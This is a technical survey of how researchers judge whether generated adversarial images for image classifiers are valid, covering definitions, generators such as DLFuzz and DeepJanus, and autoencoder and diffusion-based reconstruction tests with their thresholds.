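# Checking whether generated adversarial images are valid inputs: reconstruction tests and visual inspection

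## What counts as a valid adversarial image

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. An adversarial image is a picture made or altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label. In the best-known form, an attacker changes the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph so slightly that people see no difference. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) shows a school bus that a classifier labels "ostrich" after such a change. Researchers make these images to measure how easily a classifier fails, to find faults they can repair, and to judge what an attacker could do. However, a label can be wrong only if the picture has a right one, and the programs that search for adversarial images sometimes return static, smears, or a clean picture of some other class.

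A classifier's output does not show whether an image is valid. Most image classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. For each image, the network computes one number per class. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020, *SINVAD*), and the class with the largest number becomes the label. The network therefore picks one of its classes even when none fits, so a classifier of animals labels a photo of a car as an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compare this with a function that computes square roots. A programmer can make that function raise an error on a negative number, but a network accepts any array of pixels with the right dimensions.

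Far more images fall outside a classification task than inside it. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each pixel at one of 256 levels. The format allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and a random one looks like static. Researchers usually picture the tiny part that shows digits as a *data manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. Slanting a stroke or closing a loop moves an image along this surface. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) draws one such surface for each class. A change that takes a 5 off its surface tends to look like random noise. A change along the surface alters something a reader could name, such as the boldness of a stroke, and if it goes far enough the 5 becomes a 6. The true manifold of a real dataset is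 unknown, so "on-manifold" in practice means on an approximation that a model has learned from the data.

### Five properties of a handwritten 5

Suppose a program alters an MNIST image of a 5 until the classifier under test returns another digit. The resulting image is *in-distribution* if it is likely under the distribution that the training images came from. It is *valid* if people recognise it as a digit and can confidently say which one. It is *realistic* if it could plausibly have been produced the way such images normally are, in this case by someone writing a digit. It is *label-preserving* if it still shows a 5. Its alteration is *imperceptible* if people rate the image as no more modified than clean images, within a stated margin.

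The table applies these definitions to five imaginary results.

| What the program did to the 5 | In-distribution | Valid | Realistic | Label-preserving | Imperceptible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened its tail a little | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Turned the black background grey | no | yes | as handwriting, yes; as an MNIST image, no | yes | no |
| Redrew it as a clean 6 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, if shown alone |
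| Rebuilt it out of checkerboard tiles | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Buried it in static | no | no | no | no | no |

This report follows Riccio and Tonella in calling an input valid if "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The human should be an expert in the domain, which for digits means almost anyone who can read. The definition doesn't depend on the training data, so the grey 5 is valid. MNIST digits all have black backgrounds, and programs that edit pixels often lighten them. Riccio and Tonella's human assessors still recognised most of these digits, while automatic validators trained on MNIST rejected many of them. Those rejections are correct if validity means being likely under the data distribution, because, as Stutz and colleagues observe, when background pixels are constant throughout a dataset, an image that changes them has zero probability under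 that distribution.

The clean 6 has the opposite defect. It passes every check of the finished image alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares it with the class of the starting image. If the classifier returns "6", it is correct, but a program that still uses "5" as the expected label records a false failure. Studies can easily conflate this defect with invalidity. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors answered yes or no to whether each image was a valid example of its class. A "no" could mean either an unreadable image or a clear digit of another class.

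Realism is harder to pin down. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls a picture realistic if it is a plausible sample of a chosen distribution P, so the verdict changes with P: an MNIST image is realistic as a digit and unrealistic as a natural photograph. It is tempting to read "plausible" as "probable", but that reading fails. If a program simulates many tosses of a coin with a very slight bias towards heads, the single most probable sequence is all heads, yet anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug. Asking for a typical probability instead of a high one does not help, because with a fair coin every sequence of N tosses has the same probability, 2⁻ᴺ. Theis proposes the score

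U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and a low score means a realistic x. For a fair coin the first term is N bits whatever the sequence. A very short program prints N heads, so that sequence scores close to N, while an irregular sequence needs a program about as long as itself and scores close to zero. No algorithm can compute K exactly, and Theis offers the formula as a standard against which to judge practical measures. For the handwritten 5 the consequence is that a high likelihood under some model of MNIST does not guarantee a picture that looks like a member of MNIST. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) adds a further difficulty: measures that compare whole distributions describe a set of images, while people judge realism one image at a time.

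Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity, noting that a digitally altered dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Other researchers disagree about whether such an image is a fair test. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, admit only images that look realistic to people. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, reject that limit and admit any image with a recognisable class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) takes the stricter view that cartoon-like images are arguably not valid test inputs, even when the object in them is identifiable. The disagreement is partly about what the classifier is for, since a developer whose classifier will receive only camera images has little reason to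 test it on cartoons. Loose vocabulary also contributes. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists pixel distances, automatic naturalness scores and manual inspection all under "input validity", although a pixel distance measures closeness to the original image and a naturalness score measures something nearer to realism.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a formal definition for "unrestricted" adversarial images, meaning those whose alteration no limit on pixel changes describes. Let x be a clean image with exactly one correct label, which the classifier f returns, and let x′ be the altered image. Write P_H(y | x) for the distribution of labels y that people give to x, and R_H(x) for their rating of how modified x looks. Then x′ has to meet three conditions:

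1. People's most common label is the same for both images: argmax P_H(y | x) = argmax P_H(y | x′).
2. The classifier disagrees with people about the altered image: f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′).
3. The average ratings of modification differ by no more than a tolerance Δ: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, with x drawn from the source of the clean images.

Condition 1 is label preservation. It only partly ensures validity, because "5" can remain the most common answer for a smudge even when people give six different answers and none of them is confident. Condition 2 makes the image adversarial and corresponds to none of the five properties. Condition 3 is imperceptibility, which Fazlija and colleagues tie to the source of the clean images. They deliberately leave out photographic realism. ImageNet, a large collection of real-world photographs, includes old pictures with low resolution and uneven lighting,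 so an altered image with the same flaws should pass. The clean 6 meets condition 3 but fails condition 1. No condition involves a likelihood, so being in-distribution enters the definition only through the raters' judgment.

### Models that encode and generate images

Many programs that generate adversarial images, and many validators that screen them, use neural networks that model a whole dataset. One such model, the *autoencoder*, joins two networks. An encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the image and its rebuilt version. Because the code is much shorter than the image, it can store mainly regularities that the training images share.

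In a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and training penalizes differences between these and the values for a standard normal distribution. A user can then draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a new image. The space of codes is called the latent space.

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) also turns random numbers into images, but its training uses two competing networks. One produces images, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves by exploiting the other's errors. A conditional GAN also takes a class label as input, so a user can request an image of the digit 5, for example.

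A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise that has been added to real images in small steps. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compares VAEs, GANs and diffusion models as sources of test images, and three of the six attacks in the SCOOTER study are diffusion-based.

### Three ways of producing adversarial images

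Riccio and Tonella classify generators, the programs that produce adversarial images, by whether they edit the pixels, a latent code, or a model of the object. They compared five generators.

DeepXplore (2017) and DLFuzz, by Guo and colleagues, edit pixels. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole image or adds small patches to it. It chooses the edits partly to raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons whose output passes a threshold. DLFuzz adds faint noise in the direction that most raises the scores of rival classes and the outputs of selected neurons. It continues from an altered image only if the distance to the original stays small. Pixel editing keeps the result near its seed, the clean image it started from, but edits can accumulate. DeepXplore's lighting effect turned some digits into almost completely white or black rectangles.

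Sinvad and Feature Perturbations edit latent codes or the layers close to them. Sinvad, by Kang and colleagues, encodes an image with a VAE, adds a random number to one entry of the code at a time, keeps the changes that bring the search nearer its goal, and decodes the result. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) presents Feature Perturbations, which changes the activations inside a trained GAN, mostly in the early layers that control features such as an object's shape and position. Both methods can produce images quite unlike any seed image. These images usually resemble the dataset, but changing the code may also turn a 5 into another digit.

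DeepJanus, described in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), edits a model of the object. It represents each digit as a set of Bézier curves, which are smooth strokes defined by a few control points. It moves the points, redraws the strokes on the 28 by 28 grid, and searches for pairs of nearly identical digits where the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. Because the strokes stay smooth, the digits still look like handwriting after small edits. The method needs a good model of the object, though. Riccio and Tonella found none for ImageNet, and when they applied the digit model to colour photographs of house numbers, it produced black-and-white images very different from those in the dataset.

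Each generated image also needs a correct label. Asking people to label every image costs too much, so most generators reuse the label of the seed image. Dunn and colleagues state the assumption that an edit leaves the true label unchanged if it satisfies some similarity constraint, such as a maximum size. Whether a given constraint does preserve the label has to be tested. Song and colleagues have no seed image because they generate pictures from scratch with a conditional GAN. They take the class they requested as the expected label and pay people to confirm it.

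### What each purpose requires

To measure robustness, researchers commonly let an attack change every pixel by up to a fixed amount and count the test images that the classifier still labels correctly. This assumes that the original label stays right under every permitted change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this assumption on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range. Their best classifier scored 74% under attack. People scored about 90% on images that the attack had produced against that classifier, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their labels. The classifier therefore trails people by about 16 points, although it is 26 points short of a perfect score. The 90% figure is rough because the human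 study was small, but the group's projections of how robustness grows with computing power level off at about the same score. For measuring robustness, an adversarial image is valid if its original label is still correct, even if the image is ugly.

Someone looking for faults to repair needs at least a valid image with a known label. In the DeepJanus paper, Riccio and Tonella argue that a good digit classifier should fail on a 5 only once the 5 is unreadable or indistinguishable from another digit, and that failures on such images are irrelevant to its reliability. Kang and colleagues ask for more than validity, because they doubt that failures on tweaked pixels matter when such pixels are unlikely to appear in practice and a developer would not know how to fix the fault. Retraining results count somewhat against them. Adding 114 DLFuzz images to the training data of three digit classifiers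 raised accuracy by up to 1.8%, and *DeepXplore* reports gains of up to 3%. Images that no camera would produce can evidently improve a classifier, even if few of them expose a fault that a user would meet. If the aim is better accuracy on ordinary images, there is a case for requiring images near the data manifold, since Stutz and colleagues found that errors on images on the manifold are essentially failures to generalise and that training on such images improves generalisation.

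Invalid images also distort the coverage scores that testers use to decide whether they have tested enough. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) splits neuron coverage by whether an automatic validator accepted the image. On one classifier of house numbers, the image generator DeepXplore reached 46.8% on a fine-grained version of coverage with all its images, and 30.7% with only the accepted ones. Another generator, DeepConcolic, reached 17% on the same classifier using only images that the validator had rejected.

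In security, what counts as a valid adversarial image depends on the attacker's situation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish attackers by what they are free to submit. Someone who pirates a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed. People on a blacklist who want to get past face-recognition cameras with guards nearby have to look like real people with uncovered faces, but don't have to resemble anyone in particular. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

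Gilmer and colleagues also consider attackers who must make their image indistinguishable from a given original. Of the rules they consider, this is the closest to what most of the defence papers they surveyed assume, but they could not find a compelling real case that required it. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying detection, but an attacker who cannot manage it may succeed with a cruder image. Song and colleagues use a broader definition, counting as a potential threat every input that fools the classifier without confusing people. Even this definition excludes a meaningless pattern that lets a thief unlock a stolen phone. The pattern would fail tests of both imperceptibility and validity but still give the thief access to the owner's data.

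## What reconstruction error says about distance from the data

An autoencoder can return only images its decoder can produce. If it was trained only on clean images and its code is short, its outputs should resemble clean images even when its inputs do not. It returns a clean digit nearly unchanged but removes most of the static from a noisy one, so the difference between input and output reflects what the decoder could not reproduce. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives the goal as a low error on training examples and a high error on most other inputs. An autoencoder that met this goal would provide a quick measure of how far an image lies from the data manifold.

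### Projection and one-pass reconstruction

Write dec(z) for the image that a decoder produces from the code z. The *projection* of an image x is the decoded image nearest to x:

π(x) = dec(z\*), where z\* = argmin_z ‖dec(z) − x‖₂.

The distance from x to the manifold is ‖x − π(x)‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Finding z\* takes a search that starts from some code, measures the gap, adjusts the code to shrink it, and repeats.

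An autoencoder uses its encoder to compute a single code instead of searching for the best one, and the rebuilt image is dec(enc(x)). This image is also a decoder output, so it cannot be nearer to x than the projection is. The reconstruction error is therefore an upper bound on the distance from x to the decoder's outputs, and the two are equal only if the encoder gives the best code. The encoder was trained on clean images, so its codes may be poor for other images. In a VAE, training also pulls the codes towards a normal distribution, which can move them away from the best ones. An image can therefore have a large reconstruction error even when the decoder could produce something close to it. The search can also fail, by stopping at a code that no small adjustment improves.

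Sometimes there is no single nearest image. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) describes this with two standard terms from geometry. The *medial axis* of a manifold is the set of points that have more than one nearest point on the manifold, and the *reach* is the shortest distance from the manifold to that axis. For a circle, the medial axis is the centre and the reach is the radius. Beyond the reach, a tiny change in x can switch the projection to a distant part of the manifold.

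A more practical difficulty is that learned decoders reconstruct clean images with errors larger than the change an attacker needs to make. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes an autoencoder with a 128-number code for the planes and cars in CIFAR-10. Its reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the clean test images, while an ordinary attack needed a change of only about 0.3 to fool the classifier. If 7.88 were the true distance from a clean image to the nearest decoder output, a change of length 0.3 could alter that distance by at most 0.3, and a change at right angles to the gap would raise it only to about 7.886. An adversarial image may therefore be off the manifold and still have an unremarkable reconstruction error.

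### How ordinary adversarial images leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by building a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. The program serves as a perfect decoder. To project an adversarial image, they kept the typeface and letter of the original and used 100 steps of gradient-based optimization to search for the transformation that produced the closest image.

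No such program exists for EMNIST, a larger successor to MNIST. Instead, they took the 50 nearest neighbours of the adversarial image and treated the flat subspace through the clean original and these neighbours as a local piece of the manifold. They then used least squares to find the point in the subspace nearest to the adversarial image. On both datasets they attacked 1,000 test images, with five random restarts, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 of its range. They measured 4,377 adversarial images on FONTS and 3,837 on EMNIST.

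On FONTS, the projection of an adversarial image onto the manifold was almost always the clean image it came from, so the adversarial image's distance from the manifold nearly equalled the length of the change. A change partly along the manifold would have moved the projection away from the clean image, so these changes left the manifold almost at right angles. On EMNIST, the distances also nearly matched the lengths of the changes.

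The EMNIST result is weaker because the subspace passes through the clean image, which puts that image at distance zero by construction. Stutz, Hein and Schiele repeated the measurement in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, with the subspace centred on the neighbours' mean instead. Adversarial images were still clearly separated from clean ones. However, they had to project the difference between the adversarial image and the original, because the projections of the two whole images are very close together. They point out that the method therefore cannot serve as a detector, since a detector does not have the original.

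The supplement also gives a theoretical reason to expect right angles. Suppose a well-trained classifier's loss, the number that training reduces, is equally low everywhere on the manifold near x. Then the gradient of the loss, which is its direction of steepest increase, has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient must leave the manifold perpendicularly. The assumption fails wherever the classifier makes mistakes on the manifold close to x.

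Adversarial changes may also be nearly perpendicular to the image manifold simply because random directions usually are. In a space with n dimensions, about k/n of a random direction's squared length lies along a manifold with k dimensions, so when k is much smaller than n, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* compares adversarial changes with this baseline, using autoencoders to approximate the manifold around each image. The table gives the paper's average length ratios as angles, where 90° is exactly perpendicular.

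| Dataset | Numbers per image (n) | Numbers per code (k) | Angle expected of a random change | Angle of adversarial changes | Share of the effect on the classifier due to the on-manifold part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 82° | 74° | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 3,072 | 128 | 78° | 80° | 4% |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 81° | 80° | 2% |

Adversarial changes were more perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier test by Stutz and colleagues, where a random change would have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace of EMNIST's 784 dimensions, and over 99% outside the six-parameter manifold of a FONTS letter. Their measurements establish that ordinary adversarial images are off the manifold, but not that the angle distinguishes an attack from random noise.

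### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial images on the manifold. They encode a clean image x with label y as z = enc(x) and look for a change ζ to the code that maximises the loss L of the classifier f:

max_ζ L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

The constraint lets each number in the code change by at most η = 0.3. With learned decoders, all ten numbers of the code also had to stay between −2 and 2, the range that holds most codes under a standard normal distribution. Attacks on 2,500 test images produced results such as an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images, and the 667 measured on EMNIST lay closer to the approximated manifold.

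Because a long enough move along the manifold ends in another class, Stutz and colleagues require of an on-manifold adversarial image x̃ both that f(x̃) ≠ y and that

p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′,

where p is the true distribution of images and labels. In words, the original class must remain the most probable one. Their supplement shows what the condition excludes with a toy problem in which every member of class A is the number 0 and every member of class B is a small number ε. Adding ε to a member of A seems to defeat any accurate classifier, but the result is simply a member of B, and the classifier is right to say so.

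Nobody knows p for real images, so the group could not check the condition directly. They enforced it by training a separate encoder and decoder for each class. A decoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, however the search changes the code. In the supplement they tried a single decoder for all classes and cut η to 0.1 to compensate. Some of the resulting digits still changed class, and training a classifier on such images slightly lowered its accuracy on clean images.

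Using a separate decoder for each class replaces the condition with an assumption that each decoder has learned its class well. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their learned decoders sometimes produce images off the true manifold, and show an irregular "A" as an example. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, most of their on-manifold images were not very realistic. Reconstructing such an image with the same decoder would not reveal the problem.

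The supplement also limits the condition to images with non-zero probability, because p(y | x̃) is otherwise undefined. The condition therefore doesn't apply to the 5 with a grey background, whereas SCOOTER's definition uses human labels, which are available for any image.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model* reports that restricting each step of an attack to the learned manifold made the average successful change 3.6 times as long on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. Forbidding movement along the manifold lengthened it by at most 3%. The on-manifold changes often moved the picture towards the attack's target class, for instance by drawing a loop at the top of a 7 to make a 9. Staying close to the manifold can therefore make it harder to preserve the label, and a low reconstruction error doesn't indicate whether the label was preserved.

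### Why a small error does not mean a likely image

A *denoising autoencoder* learns to recover a clean image from a copy with added random noise. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, derived what the best possible one returns when the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Many clean images could have given rise to the same noisy x. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. If the data are denser on one side of x, the average shifts to that side. For small σ this gives

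r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇ log p(x),

where r(x) is the rebuilt image and p is the density of the data. The gradient ∇ log p(x), known as the *score*, points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest.

The size of the reconstruction error is then about σ²‖∇ log p(x)‖. This measures how steep the log-density is at x, but a test for likely images needs to measure its height. The gradient is zero at peaks of the density, but also at minima and at saddle points, which are low points in some directions and high points in others.

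Suppose, for example, that one-dimensional data come in equal parts from two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3. At 0 the pulls toward the two peaks cancel, so the error is zero, as it is at the peaks, although the density is about 45 times lower. At 4 the density is 27 times higher than at 0, but the error is about σ². A threshold on the error would therefore reject 4 before 0. In more dimensions, the midpoint between two such clusters is a saddle point of the density, so an image halfway between two groups of clean images could also have a small error.

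Alain and Bengio observed the effect in a denoising autoencoder trained on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. They drew the vector r(x) − x at many positions. The vectors pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral, so they had to reverse direction halfway between two arms, on the spiral's medial axis, where the error was close to zero. On a straight path from one arm to the next, these halfway points are the farthest from the manifold. The result contradicted an earlier interpretation that treated the error as a proxy for improbability. *Representation Learning* (2012) also warns against equating a low reconstruction error with a high estimated probability.

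In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) explain that data points would have lower reconstruction errors than all other points if every data point were a peak of the log-density and there were no other critical points. They acknowledge that real densities may not meet these conditions and treat the error as a practical heuristic. The formula is also of little use far from the data. An autoencoder trained with little noise is rarely trained on points there, and Alain and Bengio show one whose vectors in such regions lead to places with no data.

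They prove their theorems for denoising autoencoders and the closely related contractive autoencoders, but expect similar behaviour from regularised autoencoders in general. A plain linear autoencoder fails differently. It finds the flat subspace that best fits the data, as principal component analysis (PCA) does, and its error is exactly the distance to that subspace. A point in the subspace therefore has zero error, even if it is far from every training example.

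Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, measured reconstruction error and the length of the code vector on classifiers' internal layers. They interpreted the error as movement away from the data manifold and the code length as movement within it, since unusually long codes are improbable. As they strengthened attacks on classifiers of small colour images, the error grew more than the code length did. Simple one-step attacks were visible in the early layers, but stronger ones became visible only in the last. Subtle attacks may therefore be hard to detect from the pixels themselves.

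### Measurements with diffusion models

Diffusion models produce much better images than the autoencoders in these studies, and they estimate the same gradient. By Tweedie's formula, the noise that the network predicts at each step approximates the score of the noisy data, once its sign is reversed and it is rescaled. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the score's length to judge how close an image is to the data, and finds that this length grows with the strength of an attack. Since the length also measures steepness, the argument about critical points still applies.

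*Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) tested a diffusion model's residual on toy manifolds, where the true distance is known. Points pushed straight off the manifold had residuals 4.54 times as large as points on it in one test and 2.79 times as large in another, with no overlap between the two groups. None of these points were adversarial images, and points pushed straight off the manifold are the easiest case for such a measure.

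*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements for adversarial images. It studies purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model remove it before classification. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, purification increased the average distance between adversarial images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. This contradicts a common explanation that purification moves an adversarial image back towards its original. Two variants that add less randomness also increased the distance, to 3.08 and 2.81.

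These figures show that the procedure is not a projection. If the clean image lies on the manifold, the point on the manifold nearest the adversarial image is at most 1.08 from the adversarial image, and so at most 2.16 from the clean one. All three variants ended up farther away. The rebuilt images may still lie elsewhere on the manifold. As a set, they became more like clean images as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard way to compare two collections of images.

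Most of the movement came from the noise that the procedure adds. When Yuezhang and Wei rebuilt one image repeatedly with fresh noise, the directions of movement had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they reused the same noise for different small changes to an image, the correlation was 0.93. By their estimate, the noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between inputs did. The error of a single diffusion reconstruction therefore mostly reflects which random numbers the program drew. Comparing two images this way requires, at least, using the same noise for both.

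With the noise fixed, the procedure behaves more like the projection that a reconstruction test assumes. A cloud of slightly altered copies of an image shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Yuezhang and Wei explain this with a simple model in which the data follow a normal distribution and each step of size h moves the image along the score. A deviation in a direction where the data have variance σᵢ² is then multiplied by

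1 − h/σᵢ².

With h = 0.5, each step halves a deviation in a direction where the variance is 1, but shrinks it by only 0.5% where the variance is 100. Clean images vary little in directions that lead off the manifold and a great deal along it, so rebuilding removes deviations off the manifold and keeps those along it. Their measurements on a real diffusion model followed the same pattern, although they inferred the off-manifold directions from the model itself.

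Other recent methods estimate the manifold's local shape or work outside pixel space. *GeoEdit* (2026) makes small random changes to a diffusion model's starting noise, generates an image from each, and applies PCA to the results to find the directions that stay on the manifold. The method is meant for image editing, but it could replace the 50 nearest neighbours in a test like the one on EMNIST. *GeoDetect* (2026) uses a vision-language model's image embeddings. It fits ten principal components to the embeddings of clean images, and those of adversarial images lie farther from the resulting subspace. This distance is measured in the model's representation, which an attack can change greatly while barely changing the picture.

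Koulakis and Seibold discuss a theorem that limits how accurately any method can learn a d-dimensional manifold from n slightly noisy samples. In the worst case, even the best method has an error that shrinks only about as fast as (1/n)^(2/(2+d)). For d = 2, halving the error takes four times as many samples. Yuezhang and Wei cite an estimate of about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and at d = 30 halving the error takes about 65,000 times as many. Real photographs may be easier than the worst case, but researchers can't check a distance to a manifold they don't know. Koulakis and Seibold supply image sets whose manifolds are known by construction, made by moving, scaling and rotating simple shapes and photographed objects in fine steps. Like FONTS, these would let a researcher compare an autoencoder's error with the actual distance before relying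 on that error for photographs.

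## Building a reconstruction test and choosing its threshold

A reconstruction test rejects an image when its rebuilt version differs too much from it. Published tests measure the difference in several ways and set the limit in several ways, but the procedure is much the same:

1. Train an autoencoder on the same images as the classifier under test. With other training data, a rejection could merely reflect a difference between the two datasets.
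2. Choose a score that compares an image with its reconstruction.
3. Set a threshold using clean images held out from training. Autoencoders usually rebuild their training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on training images tends to reject too many clean images later.
4. Score the adversarial images beside clean controls, which are further held-out images and ideally include the seeds. Resizing and rounding can change a score, so the controls need the same processing as the adversarial images.
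5. Report the share of each group that the test rejects.

The controls show how many of the rejections are due to the attack. If a test rejects 12% of the adversarial images and 1% of the controls, the edits probably account for most of the rejections. If it instead rejects 11% of the controls, the threshold is too strict for these data, and the 12% rate gives almost no information about the attack.

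### Scores that compare pixels

The simplest score is the mean squared error. For an image x with n pixel values and a reconstruction x̂, it is

MSE(x, x̂) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

For images of one size, mean squared error gives the same ranking as the straight-line distance ‖x − x̂‖₂ between an image x and its reconstruction x̂. Squaring gives large local errors more weight than faint errors spread over the image. Suppose one reconstruction of an MNIST digit is wrong by 1, the full pixel range, in a patch of 25 pixels, and another is wrong by 25/784, or about 0.03, in every pixel. The absolute errors add up to 25 in both cases, but the squared error of the first is about 31 times as large. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) therefore used two detectors on MNIST, one based on absolute differences and one on squared differences.

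Both scores treat all pixels alike, although some are much harder to predict than others. The corner of an MNIST image is always black, while a pixel at the edge of a stroke can have almost any value. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed a score that allows for this. Their VAE's decoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each pixel instead of a single value. To score an image, the program draws L codes z₁, …, z_L from the encoder's distribution for that image, decodes each one, and computes how probable the original pixels are under the result:

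R(x) = (1/L) Σₗ log p(x | μ(zₗ), σ(zₗ)).

With normal distributions, each pixel lowers the log-probability by

(xᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + ½ log(2πσᵢ²).

The first term divides the squared error by twice the decoder's predicted variance, σ². An error of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.125 at the edge of a stroke, where σ is 0.2, and 12.5 in a corner, where σ is 0.02. A high R means a good reconstruction, so the test rejects images whose R is too low.

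An and Cho call this score the *reconstruction probability*. When pixel values are continuous, p is a probability density, which can exceed 1 and whose size depends on the number of pixels, so users still need data to find a threshold. For images, this casts doubt on An and Cho's argument that the score makes thresholds easier to choose than a plain error does because a probability of 1% means the same for any data. The score also leaves out the penalty that a VAE applies to unusual codes in training, so an image with a very unusual code can score well if the decoder rebuilds it accurately.

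An and Cho tested the score by training a VAE on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treating the tenth as the anomaly. They measured how often a random image of the omitted digit scored as more anomalous than a random image of the other digits, which would be 50% by guessing. The figure was about 92% when the omitted digit was 0 or 2, but 13.6% when it was 1. The VAE rebuilt 1s better than most of the digits it was trained on. An and Cho suggest that it had learned the vertical stroke from digits such as 4, 7 and 9. A plain autoencoder scored 13.5% on 1s, so modelling the variance didn't help with that digit, although it raised the figure for most others.

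### Scores that consult the classifier

Subtle attacks change the pixels so little that the reconstruction error may hardly move. Meng added a detector for such cases that compares what the classifier makes of an image and of its reconstruction. Let f(x) be the classifier's list of class probabilities and ae(x) the rebuilt image. Writing P = f(x), Q = f(ae(x)) and M = (P + Q)/2, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

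JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ),

which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they diverge.

When a classifier is very confident, the divergence can be close to zero even if the raw scores change a lot. A network computes a raw score for each class and then converts these scores to probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and their raw scores differ by 20 for the image and by 10 for its reconstruction. The winning class gets a probability above 0.9999 both times. Meng divides the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before the conversion. With T = 10 the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the change is visible. On CIFAR-10 he used two detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40. The lower temperature worked better on attacks that only just fooled the classifier, and the higher one on attacks that made it confidently wrong.

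Meng built these detectors as part of MagNet, a defence that discards suspicious images and rebuilds the rest before passing them to the classifier. Against attacks that ignored the defence, it rejected or correctly classified at least 92% of adversarial images on MNIST and 76% on CIFAR-10. With the detectors switched off, an attack optimised against the autoencoder that rebuilds the images cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about zero. Choosing one of eight autoencoders at random for each test brought it back to about 80%.

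A more basic problem with using label agreement to judge validity is that it responds to the classifier's mistake. Suppose an attack adds faint noise to a clear 5, the classifier returns "3", and the autoencoder removes the noise. The classifier then labels the reconstruction "5", so the labels disagree and the test flags an image that anyone could read. But a meaningless smear may get the same wrong label before and after reconstruction, and pass. A defence should flag the first image, but a tester who wants readable failures should keep it and discard the smear.

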